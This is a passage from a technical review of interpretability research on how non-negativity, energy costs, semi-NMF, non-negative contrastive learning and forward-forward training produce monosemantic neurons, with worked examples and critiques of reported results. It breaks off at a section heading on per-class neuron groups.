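A neuron that computes e₁ + e₂, where both factors range from −1 to 1, needs a bias of 2 to keep its activity non-negative if the data include the corner where both are −1. The square of that bias is 4. Two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, and their squares add up to 2, so they use less energy. If the corner is missing and e₁ + e₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, with a square of 1.44, and uses less energy than the two separate neurons. Mixing uses less energy only when this bias is below √2 ≈ 1.41,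 so the missing corner has to be large enough to bring it under that value.

This comparison assumes that the factors remain uncorrelated and average zero. For any two factors s₁ and s₂, measured from their means, the full condition is that every mixture with non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

Here min is the lowest value in the data, and each factor's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The left side minus the right side is how much more energy the mixed neuron needs than two separate ones. If every mixture satisfies the inequality, each neuron in the best linear code has a single factor; otherwise, the best code is at least partly mixed. The inequality always holds when all the extreme corners occur in the data.

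Strong correlation therefore does not by itself prevent recovery of the factors. Suppose two factors are each −1 or 1 and agree 90 per cent of the time, for a correlation of 0.8. For the mixture s₁ − s₂, the left side is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the right side is 2, so separate neurons still use less energy. ICA could not recover these two factors, because its components must be uncorrelated.

Nested concepts violate the condition. Suppose that 20 per cent of images show a dog and 5 per cent show a labrador. Every labrador is a dog, so one corner is missing. A neuron with weight 1 on "dog" and −1 on "labrador" responds only to other breeds and needs no bias. Its energy is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for separate "dog" and "labrador" neurons with weights of the same size. The best linear code therefore at least partly mixes the two concepts. The neuron for other breeds behaves like an SAE unit with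 feature absorption, so replacing the sparsity penalty with an energy cost does not necessarily solve that problem.

The result extends to other measures of activity, as long as the cost grows faster than linearly with activity. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a bias of 1.4, while two neurons that compute its parts separately need biases of 0.8 and 0.6, which also add up to 1.4. The mixed neuron can therefore be just as good under an L1 cost. Under a squared cost, the mixed neuron contributes 1.96 and the two separate neurons contribute 1 in total.

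### Tests with correlated factors

Dorrell and colleagues first checked their condition on linear autoencoders. The condition correctly predicted which datasets would lead to mixed neurons, whereas a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not. In one dataset, removing a single data point turned a monosemantic code into a mixed one.

They then trained ReLU networks on images with a single bright pixel. The networks had to identify the pixel's region, out of nine, and its position within that region, also out of nine. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them. Removing the extreme combinations, or corners, from the training data caused severe mixing, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that kept every corner also caused much less mixing than removing corners, even when both made region and position equally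 dependent. An autoencoder trained on rendered images showed the same pattern.

MIR would be misleading in such tests, because a neuron that responds only to region also carries information about position when the two are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measured how much each neuron reveals about one factor when the others are already known. This correction works only if the researcher knows all the factors. In another experiment, they trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded just one object. To an observer who knew about only two objects, the neurons for the third looked polysemantic. Any monosemanticity score based on labelled concepts could be misleading in the same way if the labels leave out a correlated concept.

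The condition may also explain two conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons in the rodent brain that track an animal's location. In one experiment the cells' firing patterns shifted towards rewards, mixing location with reward, and in another the cells kept a purely spatial code. Reward and location were correlated in both experiments, but some combinations were impossible only in the first, where the rewards had fixed positions. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a linear recurrent network. Its neurons coded reward and location separately even when most training environments had fixed rewards, and mixed them only when all of the environments did.

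The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives very rare corners more influence than they have in practice. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which occurs only 1 per cent of the time. The neurons were monosemantic under a strong penalty on reconstruction error, but under a weaker penalty the network made errors on the rare corner and used less energy by mixing the factors. A real network may therefore treat an uncommon combination as if it were missing.

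### Factors that are always present and features that are rare

Both theories need at least as many neurons as factors, and Dorrell and colleagues assume strictly more. With fewer neurons, no linear code can rebuild all the factors, so the theorems, like standard ICA, do not cover superposition.

The limitation matters less for factors that are always present. An object always has a size and a position, so a network that superposed these factors would face interference on every input. Sparsity also helps little with these factors because they are rarely zero. Non-negativity and an energy cost suit them because they rely on the range of each factor.

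Sparsity is the natural assumption for features that are absent from most inputs, such as "this image shows water", though either approach can work if the layer has enough neurons. Whittington and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for inputs that each belong to exactly one category. In the non-negative code with the least energy, each neuron responds to at most one category. They also trained autoencoders on six categories, and both their own constraints and an L1 penalty separated the categories. Each neuron in the least-energy code is silent for at least five of the six categories, and one could not tell from this emergent sparsity which of the two methods had produced the code.

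### Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negativity can also help to interpret a network that nobody trained to be monosemantic. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of A holds the activations of all neurons for one token. Each column of Z is a feature, expressed as a pattern of neurons, and each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one token. In NMF all the numbers must be non-negative, so features can only add to each other. Barez and colleagues note that activations in language models are often negative, so most work on neural networks uses semi-NMF, which requires only the amounts in Y to be non-negative.

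*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Each feature in Z is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, so adding up the group's directions shows what the feature contributes to later computation. The algorithm alternates between finding the best Z for the current Y and adjusting Y while keeping it non-negative.

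Non-negative amounts alone do not make the features identifiable. If Y contains the correct amounts of water and grass in each input, we can replace them with "water plus half of grass" and "grass plus half of water". Every amount stays non-negative, and a suitable change to Z keeps the reconstruction the same. An energy cost could discourage this overlap, but the semi-NMF objective has none. By contrast, Barez and colleagues state that ordinary NMF has a unique solution under some conditions, such as when each feature appears in at least one sufficiently pure example.

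Shafran and colleagues add a different constraint, which makes the neuron groups sparse. At every training step they keep only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each feature, or 5 per cent for GPT-2, and set the rest to zero. The method therefore does not work by non-negativity alone, although its constraint differs from the one in an SAE, which limits how many features are active for one input. In Llama, loosening the limit from 1 to 10 per cent had no consistent effect on how well features detected concepts, but it weakened their influence on the model's output. In layer 23, the combined score for steering and fluency fell from 0.45 to 0.34. A limit of 10 per cent is still sparse, so these tests do not show how the method would perform with no limit.

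The detection test used a language model to describe each feature from the text that activated it most, then to write five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the semi-NMF features responded more strongly to the matching sentences than to the neutral ones. The scores were about as good as those of large public SAEs, and better than those of small SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of units.

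To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model then scored how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer they tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method, which finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

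In this small comparison, Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, and extracted at most 400 features. The small SAEs were hard to train on so little data, and tended to have units that were active either too often or never. The public SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because their training was not tailored to these sentences. Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small tests, and note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

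The neuron groups also show how polysemantic neurons can form a clear feature together. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. A group may therefore represent a single day even though its shared neurons do not. Amplifying the shared neurons made the names of all seven days more likely. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for all the other days. The separation was less clean for Saturday, whose specific neurons also raised the score for "Sunday" by 0.7.

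Applying semi-NMF again to the features merged specific concepts into broader ones, such as individual days into "day of the week". To test whether the language model itself uses this hierarchy, Shafran and colleagues amplified broad and narrow features separately and compared which words each made more likely. In Llama, the broad features promoted 46 per cent of the words that their narrower features promoted most, compared with 5 per cent for randomly matched features. In Gemma, the figures were 37 per cent and zero. They argue that feature splitting in SAEs may therefore reflect how the model builds specific concepts out of general ones, rather than an artefact of SAE training. This is compatible with Dorrell's derivation of splitting from the L1 penalty, because a model can contain a real hierarchy while the penalty determines how an SAE divides it into units.

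## Contrastive training with non-negative features

Contrastive learning trains a network to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated inputs differently. Rotating the features doesn't change this objective, so the objective alone cannot align concepts with individual neurons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that requiring the features to be non-negative removes this rotation symmetry without a sparsity penalty. But their proof is for inputs that fall into classes, and its guarantee is much weaker for inputs that combine several concepts.

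### Positive and negative pairs

A positive pair usually consists of two views of the same image, where a view is a copy that has been cropped at random and had its colours changed. Two views of different images form a negative pair. No labels are needed, because the image each view came from is always known.

Let f(x) be the network's output for view x. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, compares x with its partner x⁺ and with M unrelated views xⱼ⁻:

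−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(f(x)·f(xⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct partner among the M + 1 candidates. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects this probability. With τ = 1 and one negative, the loss is 0.69 if both candidates are equally similar to x. It falls to 0.31 if the similarity is 1 for the partner and 0 for the other view.

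HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a loss that is easier to analyse:

−2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

The first term rewards similarity within positive pairs. The second penalises any similarity within negative pairs, whether above or below zero.

Both losses depend on the features only through dot products, which any rotation R preserves: (Rf(x))·(Rf(x′)) = f(x)·f(x′). Every rotation of an optimal solution is therefore also optimal.

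### What similarity alone can identify

Contrastive training still determines a lot about the representation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that score a candidate y for input x by f(x)·g(y) and turn the scores into probabilities. InfoNCE has this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where g(y) is a vector for the next token.

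Suppose two such models assign the same probabilities everywhere. For any two candidates a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

Each pair of candidates supplies one equation. If the representation has M dimensions and M of these equations are independent in both models, solving them gives f′(x) = Af(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input. This requires at least M + 1 candidates, so a classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its representation has nine dimensions or fewer.

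Two separately trained networks therefore carry the same information up to a linear map A. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck* (Wang and Palmer, 2023) found that this agreement improved during training on small image datasets, as the representations of each class moved closer to their average. But A can rotate, stretch and skew, so one neuron in the first network may correspond to a linear combination of all the neurons in the second.

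Agreement between networks does not show that either has found the real factors behind the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that InfoNCE can recover these factors up to a rotation. The proof assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that an invertible function turns them into observations, and that the factors of a positive partner scatter around those of the original equally in all directions. In a test with ten factors and a random neural network as the function, a linear map from the learned features explained 99.4 per cent of the variance in the true factors.

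They also removed the remaining rotation by replacing the dot product in the loss with a distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences between two codes. Like the L1 norm of a code, this distance changes when the axes rotate, whereas the sum of squared differences does not. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that distances based on any power p ≥ 1 except 2 identify the factors up to order, sign and scale, provided that the factors of positive pairs differ in the way the distance implies.

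They measured success by the average correlation between each factor and its matching unit. The raw observations scored 47 per cent.

| How factors differ within positive pairs | Power in the loss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| often little, sometimes a lot (Laplace) | 1 | 98.6% |
| rarely by a lot (lighter tails than a Gaussian) | 3 | 99.9% |
| Gaussian | 2 | 58.3% |
| Laplace | 2 | 59.7% |

The second row matters most here because each unit matches one factor almost perfectly, even though neither the factors nor the differences between partners are sparse. As in ICA, a non-Gaussian distribution is enough. Zimmermann and colleagues also reached 99.8 per cent in the Gaussian case by confining the network's outputs to a box, since a rotation would move the box's corners.

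Choosing the loss requires knowing roughly how the factors vary within pairs, which limits the method in practice. The experiments also gave the network exactly as many units as there were factors.

### Non-negativity and matrix factorisation

Wang and colleagues' method, non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), keeps the usual loss and applies a ReLU to the network's final output. Their explanation of why this helps builds on a result by HaoChen and colleagues relating the spectral loss to matrix factorisation.

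Imagine a table Ā with a row and a column for every possible view. Each entry records how often two views form a positive pair, adjusted for how common each view is:

Ā(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / √(P(x)P(x′))

Let F be a matrix whose row for view x is √P(x) f(x). The error in approximating Ā by FFᵀ is

Σ ( P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)) − √(P(x)P(x′)) f(x)·f(x′) )²

Expanding the square gives three sums. The first does not depend on the network, and the other two are the two terms of the spectral loss. Minimising the loss therefore factorises Ā, a matrix far too large to write down, using only sampled pairs. Every entry of Ā is non-negative, so if f is also constrained to be non-negative, the task becomes non-negative matrix factorisation.

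The theory assumes that inputs belong to hidden, or latent, classes, and that the two views in a positive pair are independent draws from one class. With as many neurons as classes, an optimal code is then

φ_c(x) = P(c | x) / √P(c)

The neuron for class c gives the probability that x belongs to c, multiplied by a constant that is larger for rarer classes.

For example, suppose half of all images show only water and the other half only grass. The optimal codes are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), with a spectral loss of −2. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which have the same loss, but the −1 violates the non-negativity constraint. Applying a ReLU changes the second code to (0, 1) and raises the loss to −1.25.

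This example has only one solution, apart from swapping the neurons. Wang and colleagues prove that the same is true in general if every latent class has at least one sample that belongs to it alone. The argument has three steps:

1. Any two exact factorisations with as many neurons as classes differ only by an orthogonal matrix T, which can rotate or reflect the codes.
2. A sample that belongs only to class c has a code with a single non-zero entry. Multiplying this code by T gives a multiple of row c of T, so that row cannot contain negative numbers. Since every class has such a sample, no row can.
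3. The rows of T are perpendicular. Two non-negative rows can be perpendicular only if they are never non-zero in the same place, so T can only reorder the neurons.

If there are more neurons than classes, several neurons can respond to the same class, but by the same reasoning each neuron still responds to only one class. If there are fewer neurons than classes, an exact factorisation is impossible, so the theorem does not apply. Like the energy theorems, it therefore does not cover superposition.

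### Where the zeros come from

Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with and without the ReLU. About 90 per cent of the features were zero for any given image with the ReLU, compared with almost none without it. The loss does not directly reward zeros, so this sparsity is emergent.

The effect of non-negativity comes from how training treats negative pairs. When features can be negative, two unrelated images can have a similarity of zero because positive and negative products cancel. Non-negative products cannot cancel, so the similarity is zero only if no feature is active for both images.

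The spectral loss penalises overlap between neurons rather than activity itself. Suppose a neuron has activation a for a share p of images and zero for the rest, and each image always gives the same activation as its partner. The neuron contributes −2pa² + p²a⁴ to the loss. This is lowest at a² = 1/p, where it equals −1 whatever the value of p, so a neuron that is always active does as well as one that is rarely active. Two neurons active for separate sets of images together contribute −2, but any overlap between the sets increases the second term. Many neurons can avoid overlapping only if each is active for few images.

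This differs from a sparsity constraint in an SAE, where a unit adds to the penalty even if it is the only one active. But the effect is close, because training pushes unrelated images to activate separate neurons. Wang and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on ordinary contrastive features instead of the ReLU. Only 0.03 per cent of the features became zero, compared with 69.65 per cent under NCL with the same spectral loss. This comparison is weak evidence of how selective the features were, since a penalty on values of either sign tends to make them small without making them exactly zero.

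In one network, 86 of the 512 output neurons were inactive for every image. A ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so such a neuron cannot become active again. Wang and colleagues kept the ReLU's output but used the gradient of GELU, a smoother function that also passes back a gradient for negative inputs. This made the features more diverse on the small datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but did worse than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

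### Images that combine several concepts

The latent classes in the theorem are alternatives, and the probabilities P(c | x) add up to 1. Concepts are not alternatives, because one photograph can show both water and grass. Suppose each appears independently in half of all images, and both views of an image always show the same concepts. The spectral loss then ranks four possible codes as follows, with each code at its best strength:

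| What each neuron responds to | Neurons | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| water; grass | 2 | −1.60 |
| water; no water | 2 | −2.00 |
| water; no water; grass; no grass | 4 | −2.67 |
| water only; grass only; both; neither | 4 | −4.00 |

With two neurons, a code that ignores grass beats one with a neuron for each concept. With four, the best code has one neuron for each combination of the two concepts. The uniqueness theorem holds here, but the recovered latent classes are the four combinations. A person could interpret each of these neurons, but none is a detector for water. Ten independent concepts would have 1,024 combinations.

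Wang and colleagues note that in the extreme case each original image can count as its own latent class. The optimal code would then have a neuron for every image, much like an SAE of unlimited width under the L1 objective. In practice, the classes stay broad because the number of neurons is limited and different images tend to produce similar views.

Cropping can also separate the concepts in an image, but the solution may then no longer be unique. Suppose a third of photographs show only water, a third only grass and a third both, and every crop shows just one of the two. A crop of grass could come from a meadow or a lakeside, so not every latent class has a sample that belongs only to it. The ideal codes for water and grass crops are then 78 degrees apart instead of 90, because some positive pairs contain one crop of each. Both codes must lie between the two axes, but the pair can rotate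 by about 12 degrees within that range without changing the loss. Because the codes are less than 90 degrees apart, at least one neuron must respond to both concepts.

To check the assumption on real images, Wang and colleagues counted the active features for each image in CIFAR-10. About 70 per cent of images had fewer than 20, but none had only one, and 16 had two. They attribute the deviation to noisy training and consider the assumption approximately true. Two neurons for the same class could also explain those 16 images, but the count alone is not enough to confirm this.

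The theory fits the results better when the experiment is designed to meet its conditions. In another test, each positive pair consisted of two images from the same CIFAR-10 class, so there were ten known latent classes. NCL concentrated most of the activity in ten neurons, while ordinary contrastive learning spread it over many more. Much of this result came from the labels, as it does in class-routed contrastive training.

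### Gating out shared features

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, argue that shared backgrounds also disrupt training. If a bird and a plane both appear against blue sky, a "sky" feature lowers the loss by making two views of the bird more similar, but raises it by making the bird more similar to the plane. The feature therefore receives opposing gradients. In an NCL network trained on CIFAR-100, features that were active more often had more variable gradients and were less specific to one class. This correlation fits the explanation, but it cannot show that the gradients made the features less specific.

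Their method, BayesNCL, adds a gate that switches each feature on or off for each image. A penalty pushes the gates towards a chosen level of sparsity, so a sparsity constraint returns here explicitly. The score, semantic consistency, is the class purity of a feature's activating images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
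| NCL | 53.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| NCL, largest features only | 51.8% | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| BayesNCL | 56.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% |

Comparison with the first row overstates the benefit of non-negativity. Ordinary features are almost never exactly zero, so every image counts as activating every feature, and the score equals chance no matter what the strongest activations represent. The third row is more informative because its method adds only a hard limit on active features to NCL. The limit helped on one dataset and slightly hurt on two, which suggests that extra sparsity alone does not make the features more selective. The gain from BayesNCL must then depend on which features the gate removes.

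Removing a feature for blue sky raises semantic consistency even if that feature is perfectly monosemantic, because sky appears in several classes. Cui and colleagues checked that information about backgrounds survived. A linear classifier recognised the background in pictures of birds with 93.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as with NCL. But the classifier could combine many features, so this result does not show that any single feature represents the background.

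Their theory also implies that a gate strict enough to remove common backgrounds could remove rare concepts too, though they do not emphasise this. The benefit of keeping a feature present in a share π of images is proportional to π(1 − π), and the gate closes when this benefit falls below a fixed threshold. The rule therefore treats a feature in 5 per cent of images the same as one in 95 per cent.

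### Measuring separability without labels

Wang and colleagues also compared NCL with ordinary contrastive learning using SEPIN, short for "separability and informativeness". Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, designed it for data without labelled concepts. A unit's score is the information about the input that disappears when the unit is removed:

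I(x; fᵢ | all other units) = I(x; all units) − I(x; all units except fᵢ)

A noisy unit scores about zero because it carries no information, and a redundant one because other units carry the same information. SEPIN@k is the average for the k highest-scoring units. On ImageNet-100, with scores multiplied by 100, the results were:

| Units averaged | Ordinary | NCL |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
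| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

NCL's advantage disappears when all units are included. Do and Tran warn against averaging over all units, because a model with five useful units and fifteen noisy ones would look worse than one with five useful and five noisy units. That supports looking at the top units, but looking only at those limits the conclusion. The top 100 of each network's 2,048 output units account for about 39 per cent of the total score under NCL and 7 per cent in the ordinary network, so NCL mainly concentrates unique information in fewer units.

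Part of this difference may come from how Wang and colleagues estimated the information. They compared the contrastive loss before and after deleting a unit. Deleting one unit from a dense code changes the loss little, because each unit contributes only a small part of every dot product. In a sparse code, a strong unit contributes a large part of the few dot products it affects. Concentrated activity could therefore raise the top scores even if the units were no more selective.

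SEPIN also doesn't test whether a unit has a single meaning. Suppose water and grass each appear in half of all images, independently of each other. One neuron responds to water, and another responds when exactly one of the two is present. Removing either neuron loses one bit of information, just as it would with separate "water" and "grass" neurons, so the mixed neuron gets the maximum score. Two identical "water" neurons would both score zero. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) adds that the quantity behind these scores is only an upper bound on the information unique to a unit.

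On dSprites, where the true factors are known, Wang and colleagues used the mutual information gap, which compares the two units that are most informative about each factor. Requiring features to be non-negative raised the score from 0.037 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is in the expected direction, but both scores are very low, which suggests that the standard image alterations may not suit these simple shapes.

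### Accuracy

Non-negativity did not make the networks less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen network, and separately fine-tuned the whole network with labels:

| Dataset | Linear classifier, ordinary | Linear classifier, NCL | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6% | 59.7% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
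| ImageNet-100 | 68.7% | 69.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% |

These accuracy figures were measured at a layer below the interpretable one. Contrastive methods usually train the main network with a small network, the projector, on top of it, then discard the projector after training. NCL applies the ReLU to the projector's output, but the accuracy tests use the main network's output.

With non-negative features, a linear classifier on ImageNet-100 stayed at 68.9 per cent accuracy when given only the 512 most active of the 2,048 features, but fell to 64.3 per cent when given a random 512. In the ordinary network, keeping a random quarter reduced accuracy only from 66.8 to 66.2 per cent, because the information was spread almost evenly over all the features.

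The idea extends to supervised classifiers, where an image and its class label act as a positive pair. When Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet-100, applying a ReLU to both the image features and the class weights raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.6 per cent. When both networks had a projector, the gain was only 0.8 points.

### Scaling up with CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied non-negativity to CLIP, where an image and its caption form a positive pair. They added a ReLU to the output and made it 72 times wider, with 55,296 features. After training on 2.2 billion pairs, only 0.66 per cent of the features were active at a time.

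A wide output was essential. In smaller experiments, adding the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose as the output widened, while the number of active features levelled off. The ReLU also gave better accuracy than an L1 penalty or a TopK limit. Qin and colleagues suggest that those constraints cut activity too early, whereas the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

This sparsity is emergent, but researchers can adjust it by changing the maximum value of CLIP's learned scale, which multiplies similarities and plays the role of 1/τ in InfoNCE. Lowering the maximum from 50 to 40 reduced the share of active features to 0.47 per cent. Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation. One possibility is that a smaller scale requires larger gaps in similarity to tell captions apart, and the network can widen these gaps by making unrelated inputs share fewer features.

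The large model averaged 75.6 per cent on six image-classification tests, compared with 75.1 per cent for a dense version. It did worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right caption first 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for the dense version. Qin and colleagues suspect that it focuses on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test often describe several subjects. That would be expected if the loss discourages features shared by many unrelated images, but they did not test the explanation directly.

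They measured interpretability with Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, the model with 0.66 per cent of its features active scored 0.549 and the sparser model scored 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for two public SAEs and 0.485 for random images. Clarity, like MS, tends to rise when features respond to fewer images, so it would be fairer to compare features that are active equally often.

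Words provide better evidence. Most features responded to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues could name a feature by the words that activated it and check whether its top images matched. One feature responded to David Beckham in both images and text. Another combined dog roses with rose hips, which could count as one concept or two. Features also changed meaning during training. The Beckham feature had earlier responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling.

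Contrastive training can also supplement a sparsity constraint. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds a non-negative contrastive loss to an SAE and reports fewer dead units. It cites the uniqueness theorem as support, but its loss pairs each code with itself rather than with a second view. Under the theorem, each input is then its own latent class, so the guarantee would require one unit per input.

### Sparse changes instead of sparse codes

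Pairs can also help interpret a language model that is already trained. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) look for the concepts that determine a particular behaviour. They assume that some changes in behaviour require changing only one concept, but the code for any single input can be completely dense.

Their main example is a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for high-paid occupations and no for low-paid ones. For occupations in between, it says yes more often if the person is a man. This gives four behaviours, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender. The method is as follows:

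1. Group the inputs by the model's behaviour, for instance by how likely it is to answer yes.
2. Train a small encoder that compresses the model's activations into a few numbers, here two, from which a simple classifier can predict the group.
3. For each pair of groups, look for one input from each whose codes differ in a single number, and penalise the encoder if even the closest match does not.
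4. Require these differences to cover all the numbers in the code, so that each one matters for some change in behaviour.

The second step identifies the concepts only up to a linear map and a shift, and the third step fixes the axes. Suppose the code is (1, 0) for a male accountant and (−1, 0) for a female accountant, so only the first number changes. After a 45-degree rotation, both numbers change by 1.41, which violates the constraint. Goyal and colleagues prove that if their assumptions hold, the encoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

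The experiment used real biographies but simulated answers, so that the true concepts were known. The disentanglement score is 1 if each number in the code captures at most one concept. The method scored 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen-7B, while an encoder trained without the constraint on pairs scored 0.05 and 0.06. The constraint therefore matters when the data satisfy the assumption.

Public SAEs for Llama did worse. The two units that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49, and even the best unit for each known concept, chosen using labels, reached 0.76. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the behaviour in question and has exactly as many units as there are concepts. An SAE has to cover everything the model represents and may split occupation into many narrower units.

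Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's real refusals of harmful requests, using three groups based on the probability of refusal. The two resulting axes seemed to represent harmfulness and topic. Without the constraint, harmful requests and harmless ones that only looked harmful differed along both axes. Nobody knows the true concepts in this case, and the axis labels come from looking at a plot. It is also impossible to check whether the behaviours differ by single concepts, or whether two was the right number of concepts to look for.

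## The Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward algorithm

Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward (GCFF) is a training algorithm from July 2026 that combines contrastive pairs with a separate group of neurons for each class of images. Its developers report that it finds monosemantic neurons in CLIP's embeddings without a sparsity constraint. But the class labels leave most neurons inactive for any one training image, and the developers evaluated only neurons they had pre-screened.

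GCFF comes from research on alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Its developers point out that the brain's visual system develops highly selective neurons, arranged from simple to abstract, through learning rules that operate within each layer. They therefore asked whether a layer-by-layer algorithm would also produce monosemantic neurons in artificial networks.

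### Forward-forward training

Backpropagation measures the error at the network's output and passes it back through every layer to adjust the weights. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed forward-forward training, in which each layer has its own objective and no error travels backwards. The network processes real (positive) data in one pass and fake (negative) data in another, and each layer learns to be very active for the positive data and less active for the negative data. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) notes that this saves memory because a layer doesn't need to keep its activations between the passes.

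A layer's goodness is the sum of its squared activations. If yⱼ is the activation of neuron j and θ is a threshold, the layer's estimate of the probability that an input is positive is

p = σ(Σ yⱼ² − θ)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. With a threshold of 2, the activations (1.5, 1, 0.5) have a goodness of 3.5 and a probability of 0.82. The activations (0.5, 1, 0.5) have a goodness of 1.5 and a probability of 0.38.

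Forward-forward networks rescale each layer's output to a standard length, so that only the pattern of activity reaches the next layer. Otherwise, the next layer could reach high goodness for positive inputs just by copying the length of the vector it received.

Hinton chose the sum of squares without deriving it. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, worked out when it is the best choice. If the neurons' values before the ReLU are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a shared variance that is larger for positive inputs, the sum of squares contains all the layer's information about whether an input is positive.

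### Summed pairs

Forward-forward training needs negative inputs that resemble real data but aren't real. For handwritten digits, Hinton combined parts of two different digits into one image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, argue that this doesn't extend well to photographs. Their method, SCFF, makes a positive input by pairing an image with itself and a negative input by pairing two different images.

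At first the two images sit side by side, each with its own weights. Chen and colleagues prove that the two sets of weights converge to the same values, because swapping the images should make no difference. The network can therefore simply add the images, so a positive input is x + x and a negative one is x + y. With G₊ and G₋ for the goodness of the two sums, averaged over the layer's neurons, each layer minimises

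−log σ(G₊ − θ₊) − log σ(θ₋ − G₋)

The first term pushes the goodness of positive sums above one threshold, and the second pushes the goodness of negative sums below another.

A short calculation shows why this is a contrastive objective. Let a and b be a layer's responses to images x and y, and ignore the ReLU for now. The two positive sums produce the responses 2a and 2b, and the negative sum produces a + b. The average squared length of the positive responses exceeds that of the negative one by

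½(|2a|² + |2b|²) − |a + b|² = |a − b|²

The layer can therefore widen the gap in goodness by responding differently to different images. Averaged over all pairs, this gap is twice the total variance of the responses. If the size of its weights were fixed, a layer without ReLU would favour the directions along which its inputs vary most, as principal component analysis does.

Chen and colleagues explain that the negative sums are useful because of where they lie. If two classes have means μ₁ and μ₂, the positive sums cluster around 2μ₁ and 2μ₂, and the negative sums, which add one image from each class, cluster halfway between them. They give both kinds of sum covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of a single class. This is wrong for the positive sums, because doubling an image multiplies its covariance by four.

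The correction matters for pairs within a class, where positive and negative sums have the same mean and differ only in covariance, which is 4Σ for positive sums and 2Σ for negative ones. If the responses are Gaussian, with the mean removed and a variance of 1 per neuron for single images, squared activity is the best signal for telling the two apart. Goodness per neuron then averages 4 for positive sums and 2 for negative ones, and the best threshold is 2.77 by Giannitrapani and Frezza's formula. A layer can therefore learn even when all the pairs come from one class, such as dogs.

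### One group of neurons per class

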